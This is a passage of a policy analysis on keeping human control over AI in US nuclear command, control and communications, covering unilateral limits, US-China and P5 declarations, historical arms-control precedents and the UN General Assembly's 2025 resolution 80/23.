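A President might object that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, so Congress cannot dictate how to fight a nuclear war. The objection is weaker against this ban than against a law forbidding the first use of nuclear weapons, because the ban removes only the option of handing the decision to a machine. Also, while a President can give an unlawful order in minutes, an automated launch system would take years to design, fund and test, and Congress controls the money throughout. Congress already sets parts of the nuclear posture by law. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* notes that every annual act since fiscal 2017 has forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 land-based missiles, and that the 2026 act wrote this minimum into the permanent US Code.

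The Senate ban is legally the strongest of these rules, but it covers much less than the 2022 sentence. Like the Biden-Xi statement, it applies only to the decision itself, so it would not restrict AI in warning or advice. A system that released launch authority to a crew in a bunker might also be lawful.

### The case for acting alone

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that each state should manage the risks of its own use, partly because no state could check another's promises about software. Acting alone is also faster than negotiating. A presidential order takes one signature, whereas Washington spent about two years getting a single sentence from Beijing. Self-imposed limits also make Americans safer even if no other country follows, because a false alarm in Colorado is just as dangerous whatever software Moscow uses.

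Suppose, for illustration, that the annual chance of a nuclear war started by an American mistake is 3 in 100,000, by a Russian mistake 5 in 100,000, and by a Chinese mistake 2 in 100,000, for a total of 10 in 100,000. If the United States halves its own share, the total falls by 1.5, to 8.5. If its example persuaded both of the others to halve theirs, the total would fall by a further 3.5. The direct benefit is therefore worth more than the example unless the chance that both would follow is above 43%. A limit can be worth adopting even if no other country follows, though most of the danger would remain.

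A limit directly reduces the risk of an American mistake only if it changes what the United States would otherwise do. A promise never to let AI order a launch does not reduce that risk if nobody was planning to let it. Limits on AI in warning and advice would reduce it, because the Pentagon does want to use AI for those tasks.

Restraint may also give Washington standing to ask others for the same. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that the 2022 sentence was a first among the five recognised nuclear powers, that Britain and France adopted versions later that year, and that China followed in 2024. In the public record, however, Britain's pledge and the three allies' joint paper both appeared before the public version of the American review, and the allies may well have worked on the language together. China's promise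 was much narrower, and Vaddi himself would not call it an agreement. Still, it is hard to see how Washington could have obtained even that much while refusing to make the promise itself.

### Cheap promises and three precedents

A pledge that requires a government to give up nothing doesn't prove its intentions, because a government that secretly meant to automate its forces could make the same pledge just as easily. By one insider's account, the 2022 pledge required the United States to give up very little. Chris McGuire, who suggested the language at the White House in 2021, recalled in the same ChinaTalk discussion that Pentagon officials thought it weird and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks it got into the review almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about. Such rules can also be short-lived, as rivals can see from the 2024 memorandum, which lasted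 less than twenty months.

Pledges that require little sacrifice still do some good at home, because an engineer or programme manager can cite one when a contractor proposes to remove a human step. But to serve as evidence for Moscow or Beijing, a pledge needs to involve a visible sacrifice or constraint, such as a cancelled programme or a law that the next President cannot quietly withdraw.

Washington has acted first with other weapons, and that record offers some evidence of whether rivals follow. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. Britain had already proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first opposed this, then accepted it in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Moscow signed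 and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons led to a treaty but failed to stop the Soviet programme. The United States still gave up little, because Nixon's advisers saw limited military use for germs in a country with nuclear weapons. The case is the most worrying precedent for AI because a computer that recommends a launch looks like any other computer, just as a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory.

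The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 went much better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He invited Moscow to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads from deployment without a treaty.

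Bush's offer gave up weapons, and American allies and crews could see them being removed. It also suited Gorbachev, who had survived a coup attempt in August and had his own reasons to want scattered warheads back under central control. Nobody verified the results, and American officials have since complained that Russia did not complete its reductions. Congress, for its part, has directed the Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush did. So a unilateral step can bring a fast and large response when the other side already wants to act, but the result may not last without a treaty.

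In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, five months after a Russian test had scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. More than thirty countries made the same pledge, most of them American allies or partners. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a halt to such tests. Of the four countries that had carried them out, only the United States supported the resolution, while Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. The pledge thus won over countries that had little to give up, but it isolated the states that refused. Anybody who tracks objects in orbit would notice a violation.

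AI in NC3 is about as hard to observe from outside as biological weapons, and its politics so far resemble those of the anti-satellite pledge. If Washington tightens its own rules, its allies will probably go along. Rivals may make matching statements, but Washington would learn little about their systems. Russia might respond more fully where it has its own reasons to be careful, as Gorbachev had, but Washington should not count on it. Going first did the United States no obvious harm in any of the three cases, because it kept other means of doing what mattered. A useful test for any limit on AI is whether it would also leave the United States such means.

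### What Washington might forgo

A limit that seems harmless today may rule out valuable uses of AI as the technology improves. McGuire thinks "no AI in NC3" would be profoundly wrong because AI could do so much to improve early warning and detection. Vaddi gives two examples of what planners might want later. During a nuclear war, AI could track which targets had been destroyed so that the President would not order strikes on them again. Thirty years from now, the President might approve a general option and leave autonomous weapons in the region to find individual targets, such as missile launchers moving through a forest.

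The weapons in Vaddi's last example would probably break the Senate rule if they carried nuclear warheads, because the machine would decide where and when to detonate one. Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in targeting would cover them more clearly. Neither rule would apply if the weapons carried conventional warheads. The United States has no nuclear weapon of this kind, and McGuire would be comfortable with a clear line against fully autonomous nuclear systems for the foreseeable future, because they would add little to what missiles and crewed aircraft can already do.

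The objection is stronger against limits on AI in warning systems. Banning machine learning there could mean more false alarms than necessary or the loss of a few extra minutes of warning, which is a reason not to ban it permanently. A rule limiting what AI may do alone would keep most of the benefit, and Congress could let the Secretary waive part of the rule with advance notice and a fixed expiry date.

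### What stronger restraint could contain

The simplest improvement is to name the functions AI may not perform by itself. A directive could say that AI may not by itself declare that an attack is under way, issue or release launch authority, or select a target for a nuclear weapon. It could also require that a named officer be able to lift any hold that software places on an order. A list like this is easier to follow than "human in the loop" because a programme manager can tell whether a system does one of these things.

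The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would bar an unmanned system that loses contact from engaging targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The bill concerns autonomous weapons in general, but its principle is worth borrowing for NC3, where it would mean that a machine never gains authority because communications have failed. An automated retaliation system violates this principle because it treats lost contact with the leadership as a reason to act.

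A more demanding limit would require at least one independent path from sensor to officer that uses only rule-based processing, without AI. The President could not launch on warning unless that path also showed an attack. A second sensor adds little to a warning if it shares the first one's faults, and two sensors whose data go through the same model may share many. A separate path would also guard against an attacker who had learned to fool the model.

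This would cost money, because the Pentagon would have to maintain older software and train people to read its output. "Without AI" would need a definition, and the obvious one is that no part of the path relies on parameters learned from data. The serious military objection is that an enemy could prevent a launch on warning by attacking the older path first. The rule should therefore not apply once nuclear weapons have exploded on American territory. Until then, the United States might lose silo-based missiles that it would otherwise have launched, but it would still have its submarines. A government that regards launch on warning as essential will find this risk too great, but it seems reasonable for one that mainly wants to preserve the option, since the alternative is to launch on evidence that nobody has checked independently.

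For everything else, Lin considers a use safer when the stakes are low, commercial firms are pursuing similar applications, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear way to judge whether it is right. Operators should also be able to isolate the system and limit the damage if it fails. Predictive maintenance easily meets these criteria. A tool that merges warning data during an attack falls short on several. The stakes are high, people have little time to review the output, and the tool can be only partly evaluated beforehand because nobody has data from a real attack.

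Someone also has to check that the armed forces obey the rules. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM apply a common risk assessment to each use of AI. The assessment would include simulated attacks on the software and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such trials would be closer to the conditions in a real warning centre than the studies of automation bias have been. The Federation would also give the AI office and DARPA seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear forces, so that they could raise problems before the design is settled. Periodic fail-safe reviews could then test the whole system.

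The Senate draft would set up a repository of failures and near misses and require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that covered systems work against an adaptive enemy. But as the Arms Control Association points out, the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office could then have too few testers to meet the requirement.

These limits should take different legal forms. A ban on letting AI decide to launch is unlikely to need revision, so Congress can safely write it into permanent law. A directive is more suitable for the list of excluded functions and the standard for independent confirmation, which will need to change as sensors and software do. Congress could still require the Secretary to notify it before weakening either, so that a future administration could not drop the nuclear rule merely by replacing the memorandum containing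 it.

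## Shared declarations among nuclear-armed states

American directives and statutes apply only to American software, so the United States can only ask Russia and China to keep people in charge of their systems. The least demanding request is for a declaratory norm, a shared public standard without legal force or inspection. Because it demands so little, such a norm is relatively easy to get, but many specialists doubt that it matters.

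### How an uninspected promise could change conduct

A shared declaration, like a unilateral pledge, gives officials something to cite when a colleague proposes removing a human step, letting them object out of loyalty without seeming timid. This may work best where the leader is most powerful, since few Chinese generals would want to propose something that Xi Jinping had personally ruled out. However, officials can cite a declaration only against projects it covers. A declaration about the decision to use nuclear weapons would help someone oppose an automatic launch mode, but it wouldn't help an officer who wants to keep a language model out of a warning centre.

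A declaration also creates an expectation, and a government that violates it may lose trust and face hostile reactions. The expected harm depends partly on the chance that others find out. If a state faces a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure would do it 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 2 units. The state then has reason to keep its word unless it would gain more than 2 units by breaking it. A weak norm can therefore deter violations that offer little benefit. Automated retaliation probably offers little benefit to a state with secure submarines, but more to one that expects an attack on its leaders.

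In January 2022 the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) traces the formula to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The statement did not stop Moscow from making nuclear threats, but it gave other governments a statement to cite against Russia. That November the G20, with Russia and China taking part, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that Washington had reason to believe China had warned Russia against using them. China had its own reasons to warn Russia, and nobody can say how much the shared language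 contributed.

A shared declaration also gives officials a reason to meet again and discuss what it requires. They have done so for some of the statements on AI, but not for the one that matters most for nuclear weapons.

### From an allied paper to a sentence from Beijing

The American effort goes back to the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission urged the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration built on its own 2022 pledge to get one from China. He considers China's pledge unusual because Beijing is rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy.

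The first shared declaration came from allies. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the NPT review conference on responsible nuclear practices, including human control. This was five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the contrast with Russia's nuclear threats was obvious to delegates. The timing helped the three countries agree but gave Russia little reason to join them.

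In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version repeated the allies' sentence on nuclear decisions and addressed it to all states. The final version of November 2023 dropped that sentence, presumably because most of the governments that Washington hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons. The rest is still relevant to NC3 because it covers military AI in general. It calls on states to train operators to guard against automation bias, to test systems throughout their service, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France but neither China nor Russia. Officials from the endorsing states met in Maryland in March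 2024 and set up working groups on implementing it, but their governments already largely agreed with one another.

The closing text of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, restored the nuclear sentence. About sixty governments, including the nuclear-armed United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed this text, the Blueprint for Action. China took part but did not endorse it, although it had accepted a vaguer call to action at The Hague. India did not endorse it either, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 governments endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China both declined. That refusal and the American vote against UN resolution 80/23 make it harder for Washington to press other governments to sign declarations.

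Meanwhile, American officials were trying to persuade Beijing directly. Newspapers predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear command before Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, but the two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. That month Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the allied promise. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and China last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China chose not to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The sentence on human control came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that in this field, getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting is a success.

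Within ten weeks, China declined to endorse human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, then accepted human control over the decision itself. It may have objected to the wider wording, which would extend to its warning and planning systems, in which case a broader promise will be very hard to get. Or it may have disliked a Western-led summit that had left Russia out, in which case a different forum might produce a broader promise. Washington could find out by proposing the broader text in private.

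Two years later, the Lima sentence has not led to nuclear talks about what it requires. Chinese and American officials met quietly during 2026, but they discussed American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Vaddi says much of the discussion outside government is now about how to put the shared statement into practice, and that doing so would require each side to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

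### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

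These are three different promises. The first covers every military decision, which taken literally would include a ship's gun firing by itself at an incoming missile. The second covers only major actions but seems to forbid autonomy throughout them. The third would allow a machine to run the whole operation once a person had approved the start. Unlike the Lima sentence, all three go beyond nuclear weapons, so they could apply to a conventional strike on an enemy's nuclear command posts, which almost no nuclear pledge covers. But they require only that a person be "involved", a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed.

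The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should jointly guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention weapons. It does report an agreement on an action plan for the relationship, so it does not leave out agreements altogether. Xi had already said at the White House in September that AI must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

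The two governments do not appear to have issued a common text. The fullest American account is a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department runs neither the armed forces nor nuclear policy. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has said what makes an action "major", or whether the human must approve it or merely know about it. It is also unclear from Bessent's remarks whether the promise covers AI used for warning and advice. For now, a Chinese official could deny any agreement on military AI without contradicting Beijing's published account.

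A second statement, this time including Putin, came out of Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short numbered points, one of them about refined petroleum, and does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, call the declaration symbolic and point out that it sets no date for the dialogue.

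The understanding on AI has no agreed text and does not single out nuclear weapons. The declaration on nuclear weapons has a text, but it does not mention AI. One added sentence could connect them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and could at least publish what they agreed in identical words. The bilateral AI dialogue reported in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) could then discuss the details.

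### One statement by five powers, or by nine

Many specialists want the P5 to adopt a joint statement on human control. Dean suggested this in 2024, and Pakistan has urged it from outside the group. The case is stronger now because Russia, in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, became the last of the five to put some form of human responsibility for nuclear use on record. Drafters could therefore start with wording the governments have already chosen. The five also meet regularly, and their January 2022 statement provides a precedent.

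Advocates also see value in the drafting process. To agree on a sentence, the five governments would have to discuss what "control" means and whether a crew in a bunker exercises it, and they may learn more from those discussions than from the text. A common statement would also make it easier to ask India, Pakistan and North Korea for the same promise.

Most of the gain in safety would have to come from Russia and China, since Britain and France have already promised more than either. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen could therefore produce a useful text without Britain and France. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Trump's trip raised fresh questions among American allies about his closeness to Putin, and a nuclear statement drafted without consulting the British and French would raise more. The United States could ease those concerns by showing its allies the draft and inviting them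 to join on the day it is published.

A statement by all nine nuclear-armed states would be even harder to achieve. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise how it will control them. The P5 do not accept North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state and would not want to sign beside it. India and Pakistan face neither obstacle, and a joint statement from those two might matter more than either's signature on a longer list, given how little time Pakistani officers had during the May 2025 strikes. The practical option is for each state to issue its own statement, with identical wording addressed to "any state that possesses nuclear weapons". Israel could then support the rule without saying whether it applied to Israel.

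All five states would probably accept only wording close to the Lima sentence, which is narrower than what the United States already promises. A future American official might then cite the joint text as the accepted standard and let the broader promise lapse. The drafters could prevent this by adding that the statement does not replace broader national commitments.

They should also settle whether the promise covers every nuclear decision or only the first. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a human must make the initial decision, but that once nuclear weapons are flying "either way", AI might make some of the later ones. A government that shared this view could sign the Lima sentence and still leave its retaliation to a machine, arguing that the enemy had already started the nuclear war. Adding "including in response to an attack" would rule that out.

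### The detargeting pledges

Governments have made this kind of promise before. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar announcement in Beijing in June 1998. Like a promise about AI, these pledges concerned data inside a computer, which satellites cannot observe, and neither provided for inspection.

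Under the 1994 pledge, the United States removed the target data from some of its missiles and aimed the Minuteman III, which needed a target, at the open ocean. An American missile launched by accident would then have fallen into the sea. But crews could restore the old targets within minutes at most, and the war plans and alert levels stayed the same. China had less to change because, by most accounts, it kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

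The pledge had a larger political effect than military effect. On 24 January 1995, Clinton told Congress that not a single Russian missile was pointed at the children of America. The false alarm over the Norwegian research rocket came the next morning. Clinton's statement may have been true, but it had no bearing on how Russia would respond to a false alarm, and the pledge gave neither president more time to decide.

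The P5 declared in 2000 that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state, and they reaffirmed this in January 2022 in the same statement that said nuclear war must never be fought. Outsiders cannot know whether the targeting claim was true on either date or after Russia invaded Ukraine.

A pledge about AI could be harder to break quickly, because a government that had not started on an automated launch system would need years to build one. This advantage disappears if the equipment already has both a human and an automatic mode, as the retired general Viktor Khalin says of Perimeter. The leadership could then break the promise by switching modes, about as fast as a crew can reload a target. A declaration would be more useful if it forbade building the automatic mode as well as using it, though it would be no easier to check.

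### Cheap talk, false assurance and easy promises

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Such messages can be useful when both sides want the same result, as when two drivers signal which way they will pass, but they are of little use when one side gains by lying. Nuclear-armed states share an interest in avoiding accidents, but each might like its rivals to be slower and more careful than itself. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the Shenzhen reaffirmation but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

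How much should a signature reassure Washington? Suppose, for illustration, that American analysts see a 10% chance that a rival has an automatic launch mode. They think a state without one would sign a joint statement 95% of the time, and a state with one 80% of the time, because lying is easy. If the rival signs, the chance that it has the automatic mode is

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

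If the rival refuses, the chance rises to about 31%. On these numbers, Washington would learn almost nothing from a signature but should take a refusal as a serious warning, which is a reason to ask for signatures even if it expects everybody to sign. But governments also refuse for unrelated reasons, as China may have done in Seoul, and the more often they do, the less Washington can infer from a refusal.

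A promise not to automate retaliation also removes deterrence as a motive for building such a system, because a secret system deters nobody. A state may still want one for reassurance, which Perimeter perhaps gave its owner. The promise has no similar effect on software for warning and advice, which is just as useful when kept secret.

False assurance does harm only if someone relaxes because of it. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has dropped a safeguard because of what Xi said in Lima, and a military planner would be foolish to do so. Politicians are more likely to relax. Bessent presented the Trump-Xi understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, and a President who believes the problem of military AI has been solved will spend less time on it. Officials can reduce this risk by stating what a declaration leaves out whenever they announce one. In 1995, that would have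 meant telling Congress that Russia could retarget its missiles within minutes and might still fire them on a false warning.

The remaining objection, that these statements ban only what nobody meant to do, is largely true, but such bans are sometimes useful. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each said that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. Neither had much military reason to, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. The UN General Assembly welcomed their statements in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty made the rule binding four years later. Governments could agree on it because they had made the promise before anyone badly wanted to break it. American officials could cite this rule in 2024 when they said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites.

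However, such a promise is easy to make, so it would be a mistake for the United States to trade a real concession, on arms for Taiwan or on chips, for a slightly longer version of the Lima sentence. The history of the orbital rule also shows how states can work around narrow wording. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union fielded a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit, and the Johnson administration accepted that this did not break the treaty. A promise limited to "the decision to use nuclear weapons" similarly leaves room for states to use software for warning and advice.

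## Whether Washington should back United Nations texts

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States voted no, although a month earlier, in the statement explaining its opposition, it had repeated its own promise of human control. A shared declaration needs the consent of the governments that make it, but a majority in the Assembly can adopt a resolution on nuclear weapons even if every country that has them objects. Washington therefore has to decide how to treat a rule that it largely accepts but other countries wrote.

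### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on the draft that became resolution 80/23. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as Mexico's partners. All six countries belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons and has no nuclear-armed members. The resolution does not mention that treaty, but the sponsors' membership probably made the nuclear-armed states more suspicious.

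The text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
- Paragraph 2 urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming human control and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant forums how they carry this out, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
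- Paragraph 3 stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings would develop.
- Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

The preamble warns that AI could distort decisions, shorten the time to respond, or produce false outputs that lead to accidental nuclear use. It credits China and the United States with the sentence Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima, and France and Britain with the broader promise about "informing and executing" decisions. It does not mention that the United States also made the broader promise.

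The resolution is not legally binding. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate says it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

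The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, had approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France spoke there for itself, Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives one reason for opposing the draft, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three governments then repeated the promise from their 2022 joint paper. The Trump administration thus still accepted the words "all actions critical to" seven months before it left them out of its report to the NPT conference.

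Russia's delegate gave different reasons, saying that nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from wider questions of strategic stability and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the text premature, repeated Russia's complaint about undefined terms, and urged other delegations to vote against it.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose.

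The Assembly also adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States opposed it, after supporting a similar text in 2024. The American *Explanation of vote* warned of "centralized control over a critical technology" and promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the same outlook behind the American votes against this resolution and the nuclear one. That outlook may explain Washington's votes, but it does not explain why Britain and France opposed the nuclear text, since neither opposed the general one. The joint explanation of the nuclear vote does not mention sovereignty or UN control.

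### Reasons for voting no

The official complaint about how the text treats AI's benefits has some basis. The preamble welcomes AI mainly as a tool for verifying and supporting disarmament, and does not mention that it could reduce false alarms or detect a failing sensor. But other governments with the same complaint did not vote no. Australia wanted more balance and still voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, though it said in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection, so they had no obvious wish to embarrass Washington or weaken its deterrent.

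A second possible reason is the disarmament language, since some American officials may dislike wording that treats nuclear deterrence as temporary. Three of the four operative paragraphs apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and the preamble calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. But Washington would have conceded nothing new by accepting these phrases again. The United States accepted the same statement about an absolute guarantee in the final documents of the 2000 and 2010 NPT conferences, and the joint explanation begins by affirming the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

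The scope of paragraph 1 is a better reason for concern. It covers all of NC3, not just the decision to launch. For example, software might reroute a nuclear message around a jammed satellite in less than a second. The resolution would forbid this if "human control and oversight" means that a person must approve each change, but would allow it if the phrase means that a person supervises the network and can switch the software off. A government could reasonably want to know which reading applies before it votes.

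However, the American promise is just as unclear about how much human involvement each step requires. It may even be stricter than the resolution, because it covers individual actions, and a person can control and oversee a system without approving everything it does. An official who objected to the resolution's scope would also have to say which parts of NC3 should be free of human oversight.

The strongest objection is to the General Assembly as a forum. Most of its members have no nuclear weapons, would give up nothing by restricting them, and lack the secret information needed to judge whether a restriction is workable. A mild first resolution can also lead to something more demanding. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, and seven months later the participants adopted the prohibition treaty without the nuclear-armed states. *The UNGA Blueprint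 on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, interprets the major nuclear-armed states' opposition to resolution 80/23 as an attempt to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. None of the three Western governments gave this as a reason.

But voting no is a poor way to prevent such a process. The United States voted against the 2016 resolution and stayed away from the negotiations, but the treaty went ahead. Opposition also failed to keep AI in NC3 off the Assembly's agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records a separate vote on paragraph 4, which the Assembly kept by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A government that helps to draft a resolution has more influence over what follows from it.

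### What the vote cost

A no vote damages American credibility only if other governments draw conclusions from it and act on them. Russia and China, whose conduct matters most, gave little public sign of doing so. Russia also voted no, and a few months later it published its first known promise of human involvement in nuclear decisions. This was much of what paragraph 2 of the resolution had urged, though the two may be unrelated. Xi was still willing to discuss human control of AI with Trump in 2026.

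The American vote was also part of a wider change. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) shows that in the same session the United States opposed several disarmament texts that it had supported, abstained on or allowed to pass without a vote in earlier years. It was the only country to vote against the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty. Foreign diplomats may therefore have seen the vote on AI as hostility to the UN rather than as evidence that Washington planned to automate its nuclear forces.

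The harm was clearer among countries without nuclear weapons. Mexico had softened its draft during the consultations, and Switzerland and Japan praised the changes. Egypt voted yes but regretted how much ambition the text had lost, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". If concessions win no votes from those states, the sponsors have less reason to make them next time, and Washington may face a text it likes even less.

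The vote also makes it easy to misrepresent American policy. A foreign official can truthfully say that the United States voted against human control of nuclear weapons systems, and American officials then have to explain how the resolution differs from the promise. Washington could have avoided some of this by asking for a separate vote on the principle in paragraph 1. Britain, France, Russia and the United States requested votes on the draft, but only paragraph 4 and the preamble's passage on AI's technical failings were voted on separately.

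### A text Washington could support

The joint explanation and the comments from friendly governments suggest a few changes that would meet the serious American objections without emptying the text.

| Part of resolution 80/23 | Difficulty | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1, on control of NC3 systems | Unclear whether a person must approve every automatic step | Call for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
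| Paragraph 2, on "nuclear-weapon States" | In NPT usage, the term covers only the P5 | Address all states that possess nuclear weapons |
| Preamble, on AI's failings | Switzerland thought it mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI | Describe the faults of AI separately, and say that they could contribute to nuclear use |
| Preamble, on AI's benefits | Mainly concerned with disarmament | Add fewer false alarms and earlier detection of faulty sensors, provided that officers can still see the original data |
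| Paragraph 4, on the next session | Leads to a debate every year | Return to the subject every two or three years |

In 2025 the United States asked for the General Assembly to vote less often on nuclear resolutions, so the last change would suit Washington. The United States should not try to change the disarmament phrases, because they matter a great deal to the sponsors and it has accepted such language before.

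The new paragraph 1 would use words that the United States, Britain and France already accept. It would also cover warning and advice, which the Lima sentence does not, so the sponsors would gain something too. The wording would still need explaining, and the drafters could add that software may carry out routine technical functions by itself, such as filtering radar signals or rerouting messages, if it cannot declare an attack, choose a response or release launch authority.

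China might abstain, because it did not endorse similar wording at the Seoul summit. Russia might vote no again, but it would have to explain why it opposed a principle so close to the one in its 2026 report. A recorded vote would at least make both governments state their positions, and Washington could ask them about specific differences.

### Voting yes, abstaining or tabling another text

If the sponsors refused these changes, the United States could still vote yes and state how it understood the text. It could say, for example, that it takes "human control and oversight" to mean the standard in its own promise. Governments often explain their votes this way, and Australia and Switzerland supported the 2025 text despite their reservations. A yes vote would bring the American voting record into line with American policy. The main drawback is that it would separate Washington from Britain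 and France unless they changed their votes too.

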